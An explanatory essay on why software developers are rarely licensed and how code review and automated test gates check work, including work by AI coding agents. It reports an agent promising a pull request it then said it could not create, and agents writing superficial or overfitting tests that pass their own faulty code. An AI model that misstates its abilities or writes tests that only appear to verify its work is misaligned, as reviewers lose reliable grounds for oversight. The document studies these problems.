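# Organizational controls in place of practitioner licenses in software, and whether AI agents fit them

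## Why software developers are not licensed and what checks their work instead

Almost no software developers in the United States hold a government license for their work, even though their programs run cars and hospital equipment and store people's bank records. Physicians need a license to treat patients, and so do engineers who sign the plans for public bridges. Software companies and the volunteers who run open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse) check the work itself instead. Typically, a second person reads each change to a program and automated tests run on it before the team accepts it. The team then controls how the change reaches users and, if it causes a failure, writes up the causes.

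A practitioner license is a government's permission for a named person to practice, and the government can examine, discipline and bar that person. An organizational control is a rule or step in the work process that applies to every software change, whoever made it. A change may now be made by an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a software task by itself over many steps, such as writing, testing and submitting the change. Even if proposals to certify agents or license AI engineers succeed, no licensing board could call an agent to a hearing. A company can, however, put an agent's change through the same review and tests as anyone else's. Whether those checks still work depends on what their designers assumed about whoever made the change.

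### What a license does

Each US state has its own engineering law and licensing board. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a template for those laws. That template, the *Model Law* (2023), normally requires an applicant to have an accredited engineering degree, four years of progressive experience after it, five references and a good reputation. The applicant must also pass two national examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on its principles and practice. Successful applicants become professional engineers (PEs) and cannot transfer their licenses.

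John Knight and Nancy Leveson (2002) noted in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that the certificate in most states reads simply "Professional Engineer", without naming a branch, and that each engineer must judge which jobs he or she is competent to take. A board can punish a bad judgment, and the Model Law lists work outside one's competence as a ground for discipline, alongside negligence and misconduct. Anyone may file a complaint. The accused engineer gets a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses, and the board may then reprimand or fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke the license. According to an ethics course from NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's transportation department, the state board can also take the milder steps of restricting an engineer's area of practice, ordering more education or requiring a new examination. An engineer who works for a firm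 stays personally responsible for the services he or she performs.

The licensing rule most relevant to software is the one about supervision. A PE may obtain a seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and license number, to put on drawings and reports. Under the Model Law, a board may discipline a PE for sealing a document that he or she neither prepared nor had in "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. States have added detail to this rule. The definition in the Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility and requires the engineer to have personally made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), dropped the word "employee" from its rule and now expects the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work.

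Responsible charge lets one licensed person take responsibility for the work of many unlicensed ones. Where a state agency must approve a design, Knight and Leveson observed, only the individual who authorizes it for submission needs a license, however many people worked on it. Licensing therefore checks the work as well as the person, but the check on the work is only as good as the supervisor's attention. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the society of licensed engineers, has already taken up a case in which an engineer used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents and reviewed them "at a high level". As NSPE presents the case, the board welcomes new technology so long as engineers use it professionally, and it had to consider whether that depth of review made the practice ethical.

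### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas was the first state to try licensing software engineers. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a branch of engineering with its own licensing criteria. John Speed (1999), the board's former executive director, explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that state law already reserved unrestricted use of the title "engineer" for license holders. Because so many people called themselves software engineers, the board feared the restriction would cause them undue hardship. No software examination existed, so the board licensed only experienced practitioners, who needed a suitable degree, sixteen years of experience (twelve with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. A 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature would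 have suspended separate software licenses until the state had acted on an advisory committee's recommendations, but it died in committee. The license drew few people, and in May 2002 the board's website listed 44 professional engineers who specialized in software.

The Texas board had asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it with examinations. The ACM's governing council voted against licensing in May 1999 and then withdrew from the Texas work. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in the ACM's magazine, explains why. When an ACM panel asked the Texas officials why they wanted to license software engineers, they said it was to assure public safety. The panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would do so. Programming had no equivalent of building codes and no vocabulary for discussing whether a program's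 design was structurally sound. Some panelists thought licensing was coming anyway and the ACM should help shape it, and some hoped that a start on licensing would push the field to mature. The majority feared that the ACM's name on the effort would lull people into thinking the profession knew how to guarantee safety.

Knight and Leveson chaired a second ACM group, which looked at software whose errors can injure people, and its members unanimously opposed licensing. Their objections were more practical. Anyone seeking a professional engineer (PE) license had to pass a general exam covering chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and preparing for it would crowd out the study of computing. The examiners had switched to multiple choice after legal challenges over subjective grading, and the group doubted that this format could test skill in safety-critical design. There was also no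 agreed body of knowledge to test. An IEEE committee was compiling one, but it had left out the special techniques for safety-critical systems, even though those systems had prompted the call for licenses.

Supporters of licensing also had a serious case. David Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in medical devices, buildings and aircraft, so their safety can depend on correct code. It is hard to justify licensing the engineer who designs a valve but not the one who writes the program that opens it. NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA (the US arm of the engineering society IEEE) and the Texas board formed a consortium to push for a national examination. Texas badly needed one because in 2006 it had closed the experience-only route to a license, so software engineers had to take an examination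 in another discipline. NSPE cited a survey in which nearly 63 percent of software engineers agreed that they should be licensed if their work affects public health, safety or welfare. Ten state boards sent the letters of support that NCEES requires before it develops a new examination, and the NCEES directors approved the plan. Phillip Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, expected at least ten states to require licenses for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably all states within a few years after that.

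Supporters of licensing also tried to define which software needed an engineer. NCEES's *Software Engineering Practice Standards Licensure Guide* (2012), a draft written for state boards, based the decision on the harm a failure could do. Code with identical functions can run in an airliner's flight controls and in a flight simulator game, but only the airliner requires engineering services. The guide suggested that boards ask, for example, whether the software controls a device that could directly hurt someone, or whether it exposes personal information in breach of the law. It acknowledged that a clean division was impossible, because almost any program could contribute to some risk. Supporters had also made progress on the body of knowledge since the ACM's refusal. A study of what practitioners do had produced nine subjects for the examination, including testing, quality assurance and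 configuration management (tracking a program's versions and the changes between them).

Candidates first took the software engineering PE exam in 2013. NCEES reported that by early 2018 it had given the exam five times, to 81 people in total, and that 19 more had registered for that April. Under NCEES policy, a committee must review any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The committee recommended ending the exam, the directors agreed in February 2018, and NCEES set April 2019 as the last date. The final total is probably somewhat higher than 81, which leaves out the last two sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 15 first-time candidates in software in April 2017, compared with 37 in agricultural and biological engineering and 317 in chemical engineering.

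Tim Miller, who ran the examinations at NCEES, told NSPE that few people with software degrees were taking even the fundamentals exam, and that it is hard to attract candidates when the boards do not regulate the profession. That lack of regulation stems from a rule known as the industrial exemption. According to Speed, engineers need no license if they practice only for their full-time employer, on the employer's own facilities or products, and do not present themselves to outsiders as engineers. The Texas statute expressly counts computer software among a company's products. Most people who write software fit that description. According to the 2012 guide, such exemptions are usually meant to place responsibility for public safety on the corporation instead of the individual engineer. A company that sells a program is responsible for its effects and decides how to check the work.

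The ACM had expected this. Its council objected that the Texas scheme covered consultants but missed the employees who wrote safety-critical systems. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two Rice professors reported in 2002 that four years of licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They had been skeptical from the start and relied on what students and graduates told them, so their report is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the board's short list of 44. The consultant Trevor Burridge wrote in a sidebar to Speed's article that software engineers in Britain had been able to gain chartered status for about a decade, but only a small minority had done so because employers hardly ever asked for it.

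Some engineers still want the examination back. In a 2019 letter in NSPE's *The Problems of Unlicensed Practice*, Thomas Smailus, a licensed engineer employed in software, named the industrial exemption as the obstacle. In *Get Software Right*, Jim Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, compared closing the examination to abandoning the licensing of surgeons because too few had taken the test. The comparison fails in one respect, because surgeons may not operate without a license, whereas a software developer could skip the PE examination and lose nothing. The episode shows that software developers will not seek a license that the law does not require. Nobody has tested whether a compulsory license would make software safer.

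### One change and five controls

Companies were left to decide how to check the work, and they settled on a fairly standard set of controls. Suppose a developer at an online shop notices that the program always rounds sales tax down instead of to the nearest cent. The developer corrects a few lines in a private copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for checking before anyone merges it, or accepts it into the shared codebase. The shop builds the program its customers use from that codebase.

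In code review, a colleague reads the proposed code before it is merged. If the change corrects a calculation, the colleague might ask whether refunds use the same one, and the developer might find that they do and fix those as well.

Meanwhile, a server runs the shop's automated tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. One test might check that the code calculates 8.25 percent tax on a $19.99 price as $1.65, where the old code gave $1.64. These tests form a testing gate if the shop refuses to merge any change that fails one.

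Separation of duties is the rule that no party may both make a change and approve it. The company sets up its system so that developers' approvals of their own changes do not count. This protects against dishonest authors as well as careless ones.

Change management covers changes to the running system. The organization classifies the correction as low or high risk, gets the approval required for that level, and releases the new version, perhaps to a small share of customers first. Staff watch for problems and restore the old version if they see any.

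Suppose the correction still goes wrong, and customers in one state receive refunds a cent short. After undoing the change, the team writes a blameless postmortem, which looks for the causes of the failure in the system and does not punish individuals. The team asks why no test covered that state's refunds and why the reviewer did not think of them, then adds the missing test.

A licensing board would treat the same mistake differently. It would ask whether one engineer had been negligent or incompetent, and a finding against the engineer could lead to discipline in other states, because the Model Law lets one board discipline an engineer for what another board has already punished. The developer at the shop faces no such body. If the shop dismisses the developer for repeated carelessness, another company may hire the same person the following week without learning why. A board certifies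 people before they work and can remove them afterwards, while a company with good controls checks the work, whoever did it. Those controls apply only within the company, which decides how strict they are.

Licensing people and checking their work overlap in practice. Responsible charge is itself a form of checking work, since a PE seals drawings that subordinates prepared. Software organizations also grant qualifications to people. In a typical open-source project, anyone may propose a change, but only a few people hold commit rights, the permission to merge changes. Existing holders usually grant these rights to contributors whose earlier changes have earned their trust, and they can revoke them. Many companies restrict who may approve changes to sensitive parts of the code, and some require at least one approver who has shown proficiency in the programming language used.

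Permissions such as commit rights resemble a small private license. They belong to a named person, who earned them on a record of past work, but they count only inside one organization, and no public authority grants them or hears complaints about them. They are also harder to extend to an AI agent than the five controls first appear to be. An agent's pull request can go through the same tests as a developer's, but commit rights rest on months of observed judgment and on the assumption that the holder will be there to explain a decision when someone asks.

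## Code review: what a second reader catches, and how agents' changes are read

The colleague who reviewed the online shop's sales-tax correction had a few lines to read and could ask the developer about refunds in person. Most review happens in writing, on a site such as GitHub, which keeps the code, the comments and the decision together with the pull request. Researchers can use that record to find out how many people commented on a change, how long it waited and whether the author altered it in response. The record does not show how carefully anyone read the code, and this limits almost every study of how people review agents' work.

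### From submission to approval

Review begins when an author submits a change with a description of what it does and why, but authors often neglect the description. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter article from the developer-productivity company DX, cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26 percent of whom said they always wrote a detailed description. The developers' main problems with review were getting timely feedback, the size of changes and understanding why a change was made.

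The author, a project rule or the site's software then picks a reviewer. Developers associate good reviews with reviewers who know that part of the code, according to research summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Reviewing the same part repeatedly also builds that knowledge, so requests tend to pile up on a few experts.

The reviewer sees the old and new lines together but has to judge them against things the screen does not show. The shop's corrected lines don't show that refunds use the same calculation, so the reviewer has to know that already or look for it. Review is limited mainly by the reviewer's attention. Earlier studies reviewed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of a change and how it is scattered across files affect both the effort of reading it and the defects reviewers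 find.

Reviewers usually attach comments to a block of lines. A comment may report a fault, propose different code or ask a question, such as why the author removed something. The author answers or submits a revision. If the author is an agent, a comment can start a new run of the agent on the same pull request, as *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes. The reviewer then approves the change, asks for more work or leaves comments without a verdict. GitHub records which version an approval covers and, if the project has turned on that protection, cancels the approval when the code changes afterwards.

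### What reviewers caught when people wrote the code

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird's 2013 study of code review distinguished nine kinds of result, including finding defects, improving code that already works, passing on knowledge of the program and learning what the author intended. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) applied these categories to 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation is a thread of comments on one block of changed lines. A language model sorted the opening comments, and its labels agreed closely with those one of the researchers assigned by hand to a sample of 383.

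In 116,874 of these conversations, people reviewed other people's code. The average conversation had 1.76 comments, and about half ended after one. In 47.6 percent, the author made a change in response to the reviewer, and that change stayed in the merged version. About half of the opening comments suggested improvements to code that had no defect, and in another 31 percent the reviewer was trying to understand the change.

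Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code that the author accepts with a click, but few of these suggestions fix defects. Of the 25,673 suggestions in the sample, 616 repaired a defect and 20,166 made working code clearer or easier to maintain. Authors adopted 56.5 percent of all the suggestions. These figures understate how many bugs reviewers found, because a reviewer who notices faulty logic may describe it and leave the repair to the author. Still, a second reader mostly contributes clearer code and another person who knows what it does.

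Code review may also prevent failures. Earlier studies that Rahman and colleagues cite found that software had better quality after release when more of its changes were reviewed and more people took part. The studies show only an association, and teams that review thoroughly may be careful in other ways too.

Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision and varied how complex the code was. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A reviewer who cannot follow a change has little basis for rejecting it, and others cannot tell an approval given for that reason from any other.

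### What a reviewer assumes about the author

Because attention is limited, reviewers decide how closely to look partly by who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each of them matched questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. For a colleague's complicated logic, 52.6 percent said that one of their methods was to trust the author's reasoning, while only 15.0 percent would trust an AI's output because the tests passed. These answers are self-reports, so they show what reviewers believe they rely on. The researchers recruited through GitHub projects and LinkedIn, so the respondents may not represent developers in general.

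One reason to trust a colleague's fix is that writing it normally requires understanding the problem. The fix is some evidence that the colleague found the cause, so the reviewer can concentrate on what they may have overlooked. An agent might also have found the cause by reading files and running tests, or it might have found an edit that only makes the symptom disappear, and the resulting code can look identical. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1 percent mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. An agent told to correct rounding at the shop's checkout could do so without ever opening the refund code. A new employee could make the same mistake, but the reviewer would know the employee was new.

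Reviewers also expect the author to explain the change. According to Zhong and colleagues, questions and requests for clarification made up 31 percent of people's comments on human-written code and 17 percent of their comments on agents' code. Comments that only proposed a change, without asking anything or naming a weakness, made up 11.7 percent on human-written code and 32.6 percent on agents' code.

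Agents do reply to questions, but their replies can be unreliable even about what they can do, which a human author would usually know. On one pull request in the Agoric project, a reviewer asked a coding agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent promised to do so, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it replied that it could not create one. The conversation ran to 16 turns and ended with the reviewer complaining about offers the agent could not fulfil.

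A reviewer can ask the person who instructed the agent, but that person may know why the change was needed without knowing why the agent wrote it that way. In the survey, 70.9 percent of respondents said they would ask a human author to clarify complicated logic, while 50.0 percent said they would ask the person behind an AI-written change.

Many developers also learn a project's habits through review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, analyzes written answers about how communication changes when the author is an AI. Of the 195 respondents who gave substantive answers, 54 described blunter comments with less teaching. One called such reviews "purely transactional". This change is reasonable because an agent does not carry a correction from one task to the next unless someone writes it into the instructions or the tool stores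 it. Another respondent complained of having to supply the same background "over and over again". But the person who submitted the agent's code may be a beginner who would have benefited from a longer explanation. One respondent's solution was to keep helping newcomers, provided they first showed they understood the change.

Reputation is the hardest of these assumptions to carry over to AI agents. For human-written changes, 77.9 percent of respondents relied on the author's track record and 72.5 percent on the author's knowledge of that part of the program. For AI-written changes, 57.5 percent relied on the expertise of the person who had prompted the tool, and only 32.3 percent on the tool's reputation. Reputation is an imperfect guide even for people. An earlier study by Terrell and colleagues, cited in the second survey paper, found that acceptance patterns varied with contributors' status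 and with whether their gender was identifiable. Still, a person's track record describes one person, whose abilities change slowly.

An agent's record belongs to a product whose maker can replace the underlying model at any time, and it depends heavily on how people use the product. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected closed pull requests from popular Python projects up to November 2025 and found that the share merged varied widely from agent to agent.

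| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |

A low share may reflect poor code, harder tasks, or a tool that opens a pull request before anyone has looked at the result, so the shares are not a ranking of the agents' skill. The models behind these products have also changed since 2025, so a reviewer who learned to trust an agent during those months may be relying on the record of a system the product no longer uses.

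### How many agents' changes get a human reader

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It found no recorded review on 61.4 percent. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of a further 22.7 percent, which leaves about 16 percent that a person visibly helped review.

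The researchers warn that people may read a pull request without leaving a trace. They also had to count a change as unreviewed if someone approved it without writing a comment, so 61.4 percent is an upper limit on the share of changes nobody read. The figure also reflects the projects more than the agents. In projects for which the researchers had both agents' and people's pull requests, 71.1 percent of the agents' changes had a recorded review, compared with 65.5 percent of the people's. By subtraction, about three quarters of agents' changes in the other projects had no recorded review. Many of the unreviewed changes probably belong to projects where developers seldom write reviews for anybody.

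In the projects with both agent and human authors, people visibly took part in 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones. But a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones. A person who types a command has taken part in the pull request but may not have evaluated the code. People were the only reviewers for 8.1 percent of the reviewed changes written by agents, compared with 25.2 percent of those written by humans.

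Organizations that develop AI have a larger share of their changes reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 such organizations and counts any formal review by a person other than the author, even an approval without comment. Another person had reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such a trace, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. The rate was below 30 percent for people classed as "fleet operators", whose work was heavily automated.

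The only person who reads an agent's change is often the developer who asked for it. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that a single developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work in 78.9 percent of pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests had no independent reader.

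A developer who reviews code that an agent wrote on his or her instructions can read it fresh, as most authors cannot read their own work. But a developer who forgot to mention refunds in the instructions is likely to forget them again when reading the code. A second reader is usually valuable because he or she has not already made the author's assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues show that the measured rate of independent review depends on how this developer is classified. The rate for agents' changes is higher than the rate for humans' changes if the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and lower if not.

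The shortage of independent readers may also explain part of the speed with which agents' changes are merged. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even after allowing for their length. This need not conflict with Zhong and colleagues' finding of 11.8 percent more rounds of comment when people reviewed agents' code, because they counted comments only in conversations that a reviewer had already started. The many changes that drew no comment did not enter the average. Agents' code accounted for 6,519 of the conversations that people opened.

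The extra effort was small in any case. An 11.8 percent increase on a base of 1.76 comments is about one more comment for every five conversations, and agents wrote some of the added comments in their replies. Zhong and colleagues also found that 17.5 percent of conversations about agents' code led to a related change without further exchanges with the agent, compared with 47.6 percent for human-written code. The lower figure mostly reflects the two thirds of conversations about agents' code that went on to further exchanges. Of the remaining third, roughly half produced a change, which is close to the human rate.

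Public records also miss agents that work through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes this in a financial company's private code, where GitHub shows the developer's name on an agent's work. Researchers are therefore certain to count some agents' changes as human, and the differences between the two groups may be larger or smaller than they appear.

### What reviewers want before they approve

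In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1 percent of reviewers said they required more evidence for an AI-written change than for a human-written one, and 11.3 percent said they required less. They also wanted a different kind of evidence. For human-written changes, the most common reason to feel ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behavior, which 41.0 percent chose. For AI-written changes, 23.8 percent chose that reason, and 55.2 percent wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

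Reviewers still use tests to investigate the code, but they are less willing to accept a pass as proof. The share who run or inspect tests to check complicated logic was higher for AI-written changes, at 65.0 percent compared with 52.1 percent. Several respondents had seen agents write superficial tests, and a test written by the same agent as the code can repeat the same mistake. For example, an agent that mistakenly always rounds sales tax down could write a test that expects $1.64, and the test would pass.

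The survey also asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably fine but they cannot verify it in time. With a human author, 19.4 percent would block the change until someone had resolved the doubt, and 19.8 percent would approve it and note the uncertainty. With an AI author, 43.9 percent would block it and only 5.5 percent would approve it with a note. Being unsure who owned the change was a reason to stop reviewing for 14.6 percent when the author was human and 29.3 percent when it was AI.

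The type of change matters as well. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For documentation, 85.4 percent were willing when a person had written it and 66.9 percent when an AI had. The largest drop, from 52.3 to 19.7 percent, was for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without altering what it does. Tests cannot fully confirm that a refactoring leaves behavior unchanged, because they check only the behavior that someone thought to test. These gaps are upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came after the one about people and worded the request for explanation differently.

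Some projects have turned similar expectations into rules. The large volunteer project behind the Rust programming language accepts code generated by language models only if the contributor discloses its origin and has arranged the change beforehand, and the change is noncritical, well tested and well reviewed. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), reviewers may close a pull request that breaks these rules without discussion. Contributors must therefore show that a change qualifies before a reviewer spends time on the code.

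Reviewers may not act as they say they do. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, labeling a revision as human or AI work made no statistically detectable difference to whether developers accepted it. However, the label was all the developers knew about the revision's source. In a real project, they might also have known the contributor or had doubts about who would maintain the code.

The best evidence on how reviewers actually behave over time comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests during about seven months of 2025. Overall, 30.1 percent of the reviews in the earlier half of each person's record approved the change, compared with 36.8 percent in the later half. Both figures are low because most reviews only leave comments. When the researchers grouped the reviews into tenths by the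 reviewer's experience with agents, approval rose from 27.9 percent in the least experienced tenth to 42.4 percent in the most experienced. Comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The typical time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in a queue.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, experience predicted approval better than the date did, and reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. In January the same projects approved agents' work less often than people's, by 30.7 to 37.8 percent, which fits the caution that reviewers reported in the survey. By June they approved agents' work more often, by about ten points. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, while the samples for Codex and Cursor were too small to show a reliable change. Among the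 reviewers, 28 percent became less approving.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, with reviewers looking less closely after seeing many acceptable changes. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, whereas reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept reading just as closely. This argument is weak because improvements in the agents' code would produce the same pattern, as reviewers would find less to comment on and approve more changes. The makers of all four agents updated them during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

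Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend, in which the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the usual rate for people's changes. Both trends could be real, since a project can ask for a review of every change while its regular reviewers spend less effort on each one. The fall also suggests that the 61.4 percent reported by Duma and colleagues is out of date, because they drew on the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues, whose reviews end in July 2025.

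The available evidence on whether lighter review lets more defects through is mildly reassuring. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from humans and traced which had introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely to do so, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the comparison leaves out every change that reviewers rejected, so it cannot show whether agents' code was sound when submitted or whether reviewers had stopped the worst of it. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams show reviewers their own approval rates beside the defects that later appeared in the code they approved, which would let a team check whether its reviewers' growing trust was justified.

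## Automated tests as a gate before release

Many of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted more than passing tests before approving an AI's change. Whether that caution is justified depends on what passing the tests means and who decided what to test.

### From a pull request to a verdict

Most teams run their tests through continuous integration (CI), the practice of merging small changes often and testing each one automatically. When the developer at the online shop opens a pull request for the sales-tax correction, GitHub notifies a CI service. The service starts a clean machine, copies the proposed code onto it, installs the other software the program needs and builds the program. A clean machine matters because code that works on the developer's own computer may depend on something the developer installed months ago and forgot.

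If the build succeeds, the machine runs the tests and posts the result on the pull request. The company can set GitHub to block the merge until every required test passes. After the merge, the service usually runs the tests again on the shared codebase (the main branch), because a colleague may have merged something incompatible in the meantime.

The tests differ in how much of the program they run. A unit test checks one small piece, such as the function that calculates tax, and an integration test checks that several pieces work together. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a customer would, from filling the cart to receiving the receipt. End-to-end tests are slower and harder to maintain, so teams tend to have far fewer of them.

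### What a pass certifies

Passing the tests shows that the program gave the right results for the cases somebody thought to test. Suppose the shop's only tax test is still the one for a single $19.99 item at 8.25 percent. An agent rewrites the tax code to calculate the tax on each item, round it to the nearest cent and add up the results. The test passes, but the shop's state requires tax to be calculated on the whole order and rounded once. Three items at $4.99 cost $14.97, so the tax should be $1.24. The new code calculates 41 cents per item and charges $1.23.

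The test ran every line of the new code, so a tool that measures coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, would report 100 percent. But the test used a cart with one item, for which the two methods give the same result, and nobody had written a test with three items.

Agents' work often passes narrow tests and fails broader ones. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks in a game engine for networked play, 493 submissions passed every unit and integration test, but 209 of them (42.4 percent) failed at least one end-to-end test. Some tasks had no integration tests. Among tasks that did, the failure rate was about a quarter, so a release gate without end-to-end tests would still let through a lot of broken work.

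### When the author also writes the tests

The CI machine runs the same commands no matter who opened the pull request, so where tests already exist, this control is easier to extend to agents than code review is. Those tests record what earlier developers wanted the program to do, and an agent that breaks that behavior fails them just as a person would. The agent can also read the failure, correct the code and try again many times without tiring a reviewer.

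New behavior needs new tests, though, and the author of the change usually writes them. If an agent repeated its mistake in a test for three $4.99 items, the test would require $1.23, and the gate would later block a colleague's correction. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026), a study of AI-written repairs, calls such a test "overfitting", meaning that it passes on the model's own repair and fails on the one the developers intended. People make this error too, but a developer at the shop may have heard about the state's rule from the accountant, while an agent often has only its instructions and the code.

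*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much a language model's faulty code affects the tests it writes afterward. Five models wrote short programs from descriptions, and the researchers kept programs that gave wrong answers. The models then wrote tests for those tasks, either with their faulty code in view or from the description alone. Tests written with the code in view detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The gap matters more than the rates themselves, which are probably lower than a current agent would achieve on ordinary mistakes, because the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to detect and most of the models were small.

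In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98 percent of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), the tests' coverage of faulty code was only weakly related to whether they exposed the fault, so a team can't rely on coverage to spot tests that miss faults.

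An easy precaution is to have the agent write its tests from the task description before it writes any code, although the 25 percent figure suggests that many faults would still get through. Two practitioners writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly recommend that people write the tests for AI-assisted code, especially for unusual cases. They argue that a developer who cannot write the test probably does not understand the code well enough to ship it. Having people write the tests restores an independent view of what the program should do, but it takes developer time that agents were supposed to save.

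### How well agents test

Pull requests involving coding agents change test code at least as often as those by people alone. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) studied 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. About 60 percent changed test code, whether or not an agent was involved. Among pull requests of similar size in the same project, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. If people change tests in half of their pull requests in a project, that would mean about 62 percent for those with an agent.

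Pull requests with an agent more often added tests, and less often modified or deleted old ones, than those without one. An author has to work out what an existing test was for before changing it, while a new test can stand alone. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst with tests that still passed and did not check the updated behavior. An agent cannot see from the CI result that such a test needs attention.

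*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, tests covered changes equally well whether or not an agent had taken part, but that is a modest standard. About half of the agent pull requests that changed the program did not change the tests. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0 percent in Python. When agents changed tests alongside the program, coverage of the new lines rose in 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. Coverage of some Java changes could not rise because existing tests already covered them completely. In Python, agents often added tests that ran some other part of the program. Error-handling code was the least tested, with more than 80 percent of its new lines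 untested in both languages.

Coverage records only whether a line ran, and a test can run a line without checking what it did. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from paperless-ngx, a document management program. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a function that processes incoming mail, and the evaluators replaced the function's whole body with an instruction to return zero. The test still passed because it used messages that the program had already processed, for which zero is the correct answer.

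Mutation testing means planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used it in *TestSuiteBench* to grade six coding agents on writing a complete set of tests for each of 165 programs from a written specification. They made about 74 faulty copies of each program, each copy violating one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5 percent of the faults, GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1 percent, and the other four agents' tests caught less than 40 percent.

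The agents had understood the specifications. On average, 88 percent of their tests passed on the correct program, and the programs they built themselves passed 82 percent of the reference tests. Their tests were mostly too few and too simple. One specification required a command to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two and caught it. At a higher reasoning setting, Sol caught 46.5 percent of the planted faults instead of 31.3 percent, at about five times the cost. The benchmark cannot show whether people would do better, because its reference tests also came from a coding agent and catch every planted fault by design.

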